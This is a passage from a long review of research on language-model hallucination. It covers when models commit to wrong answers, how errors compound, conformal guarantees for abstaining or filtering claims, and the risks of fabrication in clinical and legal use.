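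The predictor seems mainly to have learned to recognise types of prompt. Its correlation was −0.05 among the 22 prompts about invented things and −0.20 among the 14 with false premises. Among the 14 factual prompts it was 0.45, which could still be chance (p = 0.066). The model's internal state showed that a question about an invented battle is riskier than one about a currency, but it gave little help in telling which of two questions about invented battles was riskier. Even a perfect predictor of the rate would give 50% for the Amazon prompt, which would not settle how any individual completion turns out.

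A larger test supports the idea that the prompt determines how likely a wrong answer is. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, sampled ten answers to each question from five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a detector to predict the share of wrong answers from the model's internal states as it read the question, before it wrote anything. On short answers from a supplied passage, the detector was on average about 4% worse than the best detector that could also read the answer, and on questions that required combining several facts, it was nearly 7% worse. They expect the gap to widen as answers get longer and need more reasoning, because more of the uncertainty then arises during writing.

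### Commitment within a single step

"Commitment" can also refer to a particular layer of the network during the computation of a single token. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, tracked the strength of right and wrong associations from layer to layer. When a sentence used "bank" to mean the side of a river, for example, a false association with money began to compete with the correct one at layer 15 of a Qwen 3 model. The false association overtook the correct one at a later layer and had stabilised by layer 28. They call this last stage the commitment layer and describe the error as irreversible from there on.

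Their measure is the strength of the correct associations divided by the strength of all active ones. It correlated at −0.863 with the rate of fabrication. The measure is calculated at the final layer, where the strongest association should usually determine the output, so this correlation is less surprising than it sounds. Calculating the measure also requires knowing which association is correct. Bhatia and colleagues accept that they have not causally isolated the two kinds of association.

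Even if every fabrication had a commitment layer, this would not show whether the prompt, one token or many steps decided the answer. A commitment layer at the first token would be evidence about the prompt, but one at the fiftieth would also reflect the 49 tokens already written.

### A few tokens with real alternatives

Most tokens in a long reply offer almost no choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this in over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. They used entropy,

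$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j},$$

which is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The uncertain fifth included many words that change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". The near-certain tokens were often word endings or parts of formulas.

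Wang and colleagues tested whether the uncertain tokens matter by changing the temperature for them separately. Lowering the temperature for these tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. They also trained models on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. This worked about as well as ordinary training for an 8-billion-parameter model and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on one competition by 11 points. Training on the other 80% made performance much worse.

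So one reply may contain several deciding tokens. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, an early token determines that the answer is British and a later one determines the name, Nicola, while the tokens in between follow almost automatically. The mathematics results concern good reasoning, not fabrication, but Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, found a similar pattern in models that reason about images, where over 70% of errors came immediately after an uncertain turning word.

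Uncertainty also falls quickly once a fabrication has begun. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that uncertainty measures distinguished the first token of a fabricated passage from truthful tokens fairly well (about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but did little better than chance on later tokens. This is consistent with the model making a choice at one token and then continuing fluently, though it does not show that the model could no longer abandon the fabrication.

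### Errors that lead to more errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that an early mistake can lead a model to produce further false claims. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, choosing questions that are hard to answer in a single step, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. Yet when asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. When its false supporting claims were checked separately like this, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

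Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that answering too early caused many of them. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a false claim that it could identify as false when shown it separately. Both models are long out of date, and the researchers chose questions on which an early answer was likely to fail.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary long answers from 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Claude checked each claim by searching the web. The table gives results for three Qwen3 models on one set of questions. The values in the last column come from applying the relative rise to the starting rate.

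| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | about 72% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | about 42% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | about 28% |

In the table, the largest model deteriorates fastest in relative terms over the course of an answer, but it still makes fewer errors at the end than the smallest model makes at the start. This is a narrower finding than Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

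A claim was also more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This could be because one error causes the next, or because some parts of an answer are harder. A biography often begins with the best-known facts and moves on to obscure ones, so errors would cluster near the end even if they had no effect on each other. Chakrabarti excluded answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, which controls for difficult topics but not for difficult passages.

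Chakrabarti's intervention gives better evidence. After a model's first unsupported claim, it compared the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two differed sharply, it reduced the probability of tokens on which they disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, across six models, so the first error did not make the later ones inevitable. But the intervention may not have worked by undoing the first error's influence, because the stronger model's probabilities also carry information about which tokens are doubtful.

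Later errors are also harder to detect. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. A method that flags claims when the model's uncertainty is high may therefore catch the first and miss the ones that follow.

### Models that can revise themselves

Reasoning models have a chance to correct an early mistake before they answer. To test whether their answers change during reasoning, researchers interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this after every sentence of Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Apart from brief fluctuations, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. When it did change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

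Some evidence suggests that models decide even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's internal state, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Steering that state reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the model often then wrote reasoning that justified the new choice. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose top-ranked word at the question mark was already the answer, Canberra, before it had written anything about Australia.

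On harder questions, the reasoning does matter. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science. They kept only cases where the model had not been right without reasoning and reasoning made it much more confident. The models often held one or more provisional answers and then dropped them. Confidence in the final answer usually came from one sentence, which in gpt-oss-20b typically raised it 4.6 times as much as any other sentence. This "commitment boundary" came after 13–23% of the reasoning in a Gemma model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models often rechecked their work afterwards, but this rarely changed the answer.

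To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the changes came after the boundary, but in only 61% when they came before it. However, when altering numbers before the boundary, the researchers also deleted everything after it and made the model answer immediately. The model had no chance to notice the altered numbers, so the test does not show whether later reasoning can repair an early error.

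A model can settle on a wrong answer before stating it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B simple tasks such as deciding whether a sum is even. They counted the model as committed once it gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 88% and never switched afterwards. On average, it committed 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. In eight of the wrong replies, it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens ahead.

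Two studies suggest that recovery is uncommon. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues had Claude label over 200,000 reasoning steps from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 14% of steps introduced an error, but the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong at 28% of steps, so errors evidently lasted beyond the step that introduced them. But the labelling took into account whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers discarded some traces with implausibly sudden recoveries, which would make errors look more persistent. The image models that Qian and colleagues studied paused to reconsider in only 4 of 63 cases. When prompted to reconsider, they corrected themselves in 8 of 72.

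### A test that could decide

The evidence so far suggests that the prompt determines how likely the model is to fabricate, and that in short answers a single token often determines which answer it gives. In long answers and long reasoning, the outcome can still change at several later points. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and Chakrabarti's results suggest that the pattern changes with size. Findings about short answers also can't be assumed to apply to long ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that detectors trained on long texts also worked on short answers, but those trained on short answers did poorly on long texts.

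A decisive test would therefore use long answers from large models. Before the model writes anything, researchers would use the prompt and the model's internal state to forecast which claim, if any, will be the first false one. They would then generate many answers and estimate $r_t$ at each sentence by sampling new endings. If the prompt determines the outcome, the answers should tend to go wrong at the same claim, and the early forecasts should be about as accurate as those made midway. If a single token determines it, early forecasts could give only probabilities, and $r_t$ should jump at a different point in each answer. If errors accumulate, $r_t$ should climb gradually, and a formula like Johnson and Huo's should predict the position of the first false claim. The forecasts would also have to beat a rule that uses only a claim's position in the answer, since later claims are more often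 false.

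## Why no account yet vouches for a single high-stakes answer

A doctor or lawyer cannot use any of the five accounts to work out how likely a particular reply is to be false. The statistical and impossibility accounts concern errors in general. The incentive account takes the chance of being right as given. The internal-circuit and tipping-point accounts concern what a network will output, whether or not it is true.

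Statisticians have forecasting methods backed by proofs. The strongest, a family called conformal prediction, use examples with known answers to turn any rough measure of confidence into a rule with a guaranteed average error rate.

### Declining to answer at a guaranteed error rate

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used this approach to decide when a model should say "I don't know". In their experiments, the model gave one reply at temperature zero and ten more at a higher temperature. The confidence score was the number of those ten that agreed with the first. If the score was below a threshold $\lambda$, the system abstained.

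To set the threshold, someone collects $n$ questions with known answers and chooses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \;\leq\; \alpha .$$

Here $L_n(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ questions that the system answers wrongly at that threshold, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate. With 199 labelled questions and a tolerance of 5%, the system may answer at most nine wrongly, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The added 1 counts the next question as an error. If all orderings of the 200 questions are equally likely, a property called exchangeability, the next question is no more likely than the others to be among the ten errors, so the system has at most a 5% chance of answering it wrongly.

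The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good the score is. A poor score only makes the system abstain more. With a Gemini Pro model, the method kept errors within the bound, and on a dataset with long answers it abstained much less than a method based on the reply's probability.

The 5% counts wrong answers among all questions, including those the system declined. If it answers only one question in five, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that an answer is correct given that the model gives one. Suppose a model would get half of all questions right, and a threshold lets it answer 60% of them while keeping 90% of its right answers. Then 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 75%, of the answers it gives are right. The paper's method also averaged 75% across six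 datasets, so about one answer in four was still wrong. The bound is slightly weaker than it looks, because it treats the model's accuracy on the labelled questions as its true accuracy.

### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer may be mostly right, so withholding all of it also withholds the correct parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove individual claims instead. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, and each claim gets a score, such as how many of five alternative answers also contain it. For each of $n$ labelled answers, they find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct. They then sort these cut-offs and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

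With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the cut-off used is the 90th smallest of their safe cut-offs. A new answer's safe cut-off is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the others. So there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th, in which case every claim left in the answer is correct.

Removing about half of the claims from biographies written by GPT-4 raised the share without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. One biography, of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the claims about his career.

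### Applications in medicine

Mohri and Hashimoto name health and law among the fields that need such guarantees, but they tested theirs on biographies, search questions and mathematics. Most of the later work on high-stakes questions has been medical. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had to remove almost the whole reply to guarantee with 90% probability that no false claim remained. The newer method kept nearly all of it, but the stated probability dropped to 63%.

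Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice medical exams. The method returns a set of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time on average, and the set is larger when the model is less certain. They removed essential details from some questions and gave others an option to abstain. Adding the option made models much less certain, while removing details made little difference. A doctor would want the reverse, since real patients often leave out essential details.

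Other researchers have used these methods to check facts that a model extracts from a document. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had two models list the findings and body parts mentioned in 100 chest X-ray reports, and compared the lists with physicians' annotations. With a target of at most 5% errors among accepted items, the method rejected every item. With a 10% target, it rejected 20% of the items from Llama 4 Maverick and 59% of those from GPT-4.1.

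Even then, 13.0% and 12.4% of the accepted items in the test half of the data were wrong, above the promised 10%. A likely reason is that Shrestha and Kim chose the threshold at which the error rate in the other half just met the target, without allowing for chance. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues treat a similar shortcut as a baseline with no theoretical guarantee.

### Semantic entropy and consistent errors

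Most of these methods need a confidence score, and a widely used one is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model answers a question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

| Ten replies to a birthday question | Semantic entropy |
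|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Nine replies with one date, one with another | 0.33 |
| The right date every time | 0 |
| The same wrong date every time | 0 |

The method works for the case in the first row. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2024) found it effective at detecting arbitrary wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would have the highest entropy possible for three replies. In the second row, the entropy is harder to use because it describes all ten replies together, and the user may be looking at the one that differs from the rest.

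The last two rows are indistinguishable. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a related filter that combined agreement between replies, stability under rewording and overlap with the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick one and keep to it, and the filter let through seven of ten such answers. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all seven. The test was small and the models are old, but more sampling will not expose an error that a model always repeats. Detecting such an error takes outside information, such as a trusted document.

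When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, calibration on labelled questions compensates for the error only on average. If this happens on more than 5% of those questions, even the strictest agreement threshold accepts the wrong answers, and the system can guarantee a 5% error rate only by declining every question.

### What the guarantee counts as true

All these guarantees depend on someone deciding which answers are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as correct if it follows from a reference, such as a Wikipedia page or, they suggest, everything found through Google. In Cherian and colleagues' medical test, only 201 of about 4,850 questions had gold-standard answers from physicians. Other people or language models wrote the remaining reference answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. A 90% guarantee in this test therefore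 means that GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably judge every remaining claim to be supported by the reference answer, which might itself be wrong.

Reference answers also go out of date, as when a health authority revises a vaccination schedule or a court or legislature changes the law. A rule calibrated on last year's answers guarantees agreement only with last year's guidance, which may have changed since.

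This obstacle can't be removed entirely, because competent doctors disagree about some treatments, as judges do about some points of law, so no definition of truth could settle every question in advance. But many questions do have an accepted authority, such as the approved label for a drug's dose. For those, someone still has to choose the reference, record its date and relabel the examples whenever it changes.

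### How an average hides a dangerous group

Suppose a system answers 1,000 medical questions, of which 950 are about common conditions and 50 are about a rare disease. If it gets 2% of the common questions and 62% of the rare ones wrong, it makes 19 + 31 = 50 errors, or 5%. The system meets a guarantee of a 5% average error rate, but a patient with the rare disease would be more likely to get a wrong answer than a right one.

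Shrestha and Kim found a real case like this. GPT-4.1 extracted facts from 1,000 drug labels, and another model judged 97.7% of them fully correct. A single threshold meant to keep the error rate within 5% therefore accepted every fact. But in the section on use in children, only 74.3% were correct. That section supplied less than 2% of the facts but about a fifth of the errors. When the section had its own threshold, no setting brought its error rate down to 5%, so the system rejected all the facts in it.

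Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual case. If $C(x)$ is the set of answers that the method gives for case $x$, this would require

$$P\big(\text{true answer} \in C(x) \mid x\big) \;\geq\; 1-\alpha$$

for almost every $x$, whatever the distribution of cases and answers. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can achieve this. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain, if the answer is a number such as a change in blood pressure, the method would have to give ranges of infinite average length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a version for other kinds of answer, in which the set must include every conceivable answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. At 90%, a set of possible birthdays would contain at least 328 of the 365 dates on average.

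A case that never recurs exactly has no labelled examples of its own, so its true answer could be anything unless we assume that it resembles its neighbours. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies when every exact case has zero probability, as with continuous measurements. Typed questions are discrete, but one that nobody has asked before also has no labelled examples.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. They proved that meeting it is essentially no easier than covering 99.5% of all patients. At 99.5% coverage, even if all the errors fell within one tenth of the patients, they would affect only 5% of that group.

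Guarantees are feasible for groups named in advance. In Cherian and colleagues' test on biographies, the ordinary filter was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Their version met its guarantee at every level of popularity by removing more claims about obscure people. They also let the stated probability vary from one answer to the next, as in the shingles example. Among answers with a stated probability of 70–80%, 70–80% are free of false claims, and this holds within each named group. Of these methods, this comes closest to a forecast for a single answer, though it is still an average over similar answers.

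More data alone cannot provide a guarantee for an individual answer; that also requires an assumption about how cases resemble each other. Guarantees for named groups of cases can be obtained by labelling enough examples from each group, but they do not cover groups that nobody thought to name.

### New questions unlike the old ones

Exchangeability fails if users start asking about a new drug, or if a hospital calibrates the system on exam questions and then uses it on patients. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested claim filtering on models that could consult reference documents. The guarantee did not hold when new questions differed from the calibration data, or when the researchers added distractors. When the factuality target was high, the filter often left an empty or uninformative answer, which counts as correct because it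 contains no false claim. The researchers assumed the documents always contained what the model needed, so a real search engine would make the task harder.

This obstacle is also one of principle, because no set of examples can support a guarantee about questions unlike any in it. Regular checks can limit the harm. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) adjusts its rule as feedback arrives, even if the questions change in the least favourable way. The excess over the target error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. But feedback on a diagnosis or a contract may take months or years, and many users would receive answers before the rule had adjusted.

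### Who sets the price of an error

The user chooses $\alpha$ in every method here, just as the test writer chooses the penalty in the confidence-threshold approach. The basic versions also weight all errors equally, so a wrong phone number for a clinic counts as much as a tenfold overdose.

Cherian and colleagues prove their guarantee for any measure of loss that meets two conditions: an empty answer has zero loss, and removing claims never increases the loss. A hospital could therefore weight a false dose a hundred times as heavily as a false date. But under these conditions, the loss cannot include harm caused by leaving a claim out. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy. If the filter removes the warning, the answer becomes more dangerous, even though everything left in it is true.

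More data would help to estimate how often each error leads to harm, but it would not settle how much harm to one patient is acceptable for the sake of useful answers to others. That is a matter of principle. A regulator, hospital or professional body would have to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error, and how heavily to weigh a failure to answer, and take responsibility for those decisions.

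### Answers whose claims depend on each other

The pregnancy warning also shows why it is difficult to judge claims separately. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging them this way is adequate for biographies but fails for reasoning, where each statement needs support from earlier ones. A legal argument that is missing its second step may contain only true sentences and still give no reason to accept its conclusion.

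*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to claims that depend on one another. The method draws a graph of these dependencies and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. But the guarantee assumes the graph is correct, and for open questions perhaps nobody has a correct one.

This gap remains mostly because the work hasn't been done. Chen and colleagues already measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question. For medicine and law, experts would also have to mark which warnings and exceptions must always stay with the advice they qualify.

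### Labels, access and test questions

Strict targets require many labelled examples. To guarantee an error rate of $\alpha$ without declining everything, the claim filter needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled answers, which is 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. A hospital that wanted 0.1% in each of 20 specialties would need about 20,000, and it could not safely pool answers across specialties. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) cites work by Testoni and Calixto on ten open models, in which the reliability of uncertainty estimates varied with specialty and type of question.

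The guarantee formally holds even for small sets of labelled answers, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may lead inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few examples. Nine labelled answers are enough for a 90% guarantee, but the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine that a clinic might have collected. About 13% of those sets would give a rule that leaves a fully correct answer less than 80% of the time. With 99 labelled answers, fewer than 1% of sets would.

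Good labels are also hard to get. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers that they labelled 50 answers per dataset themselves. Medical questions would need clinicians as labellers, who are expensive and sometimes disagree. Funding and shared collections of labelled questions would solve most of these problems. The remaining disagreements are about what counts as true, and a shared collection could at least record them.

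Access to models is a separate problem. The internal accounts require a model's weights or internal states, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish. Even simpler measures can be unavailable. For example, Machcha and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison because the company does not release the token probabilities the method needs. Researchers have therefore tested the internal accounts mostly on small open models and mostly with trivia. Developers could in principle run the same tests on their largest models, or let outside auditors do so.

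Such tests could make conformal methods more useful, because those methods work with any confidence score. Xu and colleagues' abstention method already uses a score that measures how strongly the feed-forward blocks shape a reply. If an internal signal separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between replies does, a system could answer more questions at the same error rate. Testing this would require measuring the signal on questions from clinical or legal practice, with replies labeled by experts.

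## Consequences in health care and law

Fabrications cause most of their harm when readers believe them, and readers judge an answer partly by its style. In a November 2026 study at Radboud University, readers found two chatbots equally credible, although the more fluent one made errors and the plainer one was accurate.

At Penn State University, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar similarly found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar attributes this to replies that answer the user's exact question and so seem tailored to that user. A website for checking the chatbot's statements helped users become more sceptical. A Russian newspaper report on what appears to be the same experiment, Век's *Ученые выяснили,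 как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), adds that the 477 participants received false health advice and that only about half used the fact-check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that checking depends on the person, since some users always check and others never do. Rules that leave verification to the reader therefore protect some readers much better than others.

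### Invented details in clinical cases

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Communications Medicine*, tested how models respond to questions that already contain a falsehood. They used 300 doctor-checked clinical cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a fabrication when a model discussed the invented detail as if it were real. A model that explains how to treat a syndrome invented by the user is adding a fabrication of its own.

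With default settings, the six models did this in about 50% to 82% of cases. Telling the models to use only validated clinical information and to admit uncertainty lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors did not come from unlucky sampling. This also fits the evidence that the prompt largely determines how likely a model is to fabricate.

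These models are now old, and doctors rarely ask about diseases that don't exist. But a misheard drug name or an error copied from an earlier note could put a false detail into a real question.

### Clinical notes and advice to patients

Error rates are much lower when a model summarises a consultation. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from transcripts. About 1.5% of the sentences contained a fabrication, and 44% of those fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If fabrications occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. The model also left out about 3.5% of the relevant content, and a doctor reading only the note would find an omission harder to notice than a fabrication.

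Patients who ask a chatbot for advice usually supply no document, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training or can find online. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) summarises an audit in the journal *BMJ Open* that rated half of chatbots' answers to medical questions as problematic. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports that the reviewers rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions "highly problematic", compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. It also reports that when they asked for ten scientific references, the median list was only 40% complete, and none of 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. "Problematic" covers more than fabrication, so the audit does not show that half of the answers contained invented facts. The references are better evidence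 of fabrication, because some of the cited papers did not exist.

Exaggerated findings are harder to spot. Across 4,900 summaries of research, six of ten models systematically overstated the results, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. "The treatment was effective in this study" might become "The treatment is effective", which could lead a doctor to use it on patients unlike those in the trial. A warning in the prompt is not a dependable safeguard, because asking the models to be more accurate made the exaggeration worse, even though Omar and colleagues' instruction reduced fabrication.

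### Harm to patients and the duty to review

These percentages don't measure harm, because the number of patients injured by false advice also depends on how often people ask such questions, believe the answers and act on them. About one in six American adults use chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026), but it is much harder to find out how often they believe the answers and act on them.

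Evidence of injury comes mostly from individual cases. In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide does replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the original reply may have been dangerous without containing a fabrication.

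Health rules tend to rely on review by a clinician. Since January 2025, a California law has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Under US federal law, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A professional can compare a drug dose with the approved label, but a symptom that the patient supposedly mentioned is harder to check unless a recording exists or somebody remembers the conversation.

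### What a forecast would need in medicine

A formal account would have to predict whether a specific sentence about a specific patient lacks support in the record or in medical evidence to be useful to a clinician. It would also have to identify the errors that could change treatment, since a wrong allergy matters more than a wrong appointment date.

The statistical account is of little use here because it concerns facts that the training text could have contained. What a patient said this morning isn't one of them. The model has to get that from the consultation, and the singleton rate of the training data doesn't indicate how faithfully the model will report it.

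The tipping-point account is the one its developers have promoted for medicine. The George Washington University notice presents Johnson's model as a way to understand why medical advice can turn from helpful to harmful. But the formula requires separate vectors for good and bad content, and negation caused trouble in Johnson and Huo's own test. Clinical notes depend on many negations, such as the "no" that distinguishes "no history of stroke" from "history of stroke."

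The internal-circuit account comes nearest, at least for cases like those of Omar and colleagues. Ferrando and colleagues found signals inside models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and an invented disease should look unfamiliar. A monitor could read that signal and warn the doctor. Researchers could test this by giving an open model the 300 cases and checking whether the signal at the invented term predicts which answers treat the term as real.

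This approach treats an unfamiliar name as a reason for doubt, an assumption that often fails in medicine. A newly approved drug or a very rare disease may look unfamiliar even though it is real, while a fabricated sentence in a note can consist entirely of familiar words, such as "The patient denies chest pain". The published experiments also mostly used direct questions about the unfamiliar thing. In a clinical case, the invented detail is one among many real ones, and the question may be about something else.

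### Legal tools that search real documents

Commercial legal research tools connect a model to a database of real cases and statutes, which the model searches before answering. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these tools, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucination, and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. In an earlier study, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). The legal tools therefore fall well short of the perfect oracle that some proofs assume.

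Newer tests use different tasks, so they don't directly replace Magesh and colleagues' figures. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) compared two commercial tools with STARA, a research system that some of them helped build. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states.

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
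|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Among the commercial tools, Westlaw's reported 596 provisions that were not in the reference answers, while Lexis's missed most of the provisions that existed. Missing a statute is an error, but fabrication usually means making a false claim about what the law contains.

The reference answers also contained errors. Government lawyers had spent months compiling them, yet many of STARA's apparent mistakes were real provisions that the lawyers had missed. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, and they had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw to fit its limit of 300 characters per query. The gap may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

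*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that combined a search method with a language model on questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. With keyword search, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of answers about the civil code and 20% of those about data protection. Systems that used the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so in up to 48% of answers.

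Long answers partly explain the 20%. GPT-5's answers about data protection contained an average of 18 claims, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of such answers would contain at least one. The percentages are only approximate, however. Das and colleagues also give a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. By their definitions it can never exceed the looser rate, yet for GPT-5 on the civil code the strict rate is 17% and the looser rate is 8%.

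They also found high rates of fabrication on questions with false premises, such as a mistaken belief about what the law requires. Omar and colleagues found a similar problem with invented diseases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that a model will often accept a false premise and base its answer on it. People without lawyers are probably most at risk, since they may not know that their question contains a mistake.

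### When the right case is missing

Most tests include the correct answer among the options, but a lawyer may find nothing that supports their argument. Demir tested this situation with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. In each passage, the court had cited a case and summarised its holding (what that case decided). Demir removed the summary and asked models to choose it from five candidates or answer that none was right. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding among the candidates with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

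The test included "decision models" (Jev and pplx-decider in the table), which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| pplx-decider | 57% | 2% |
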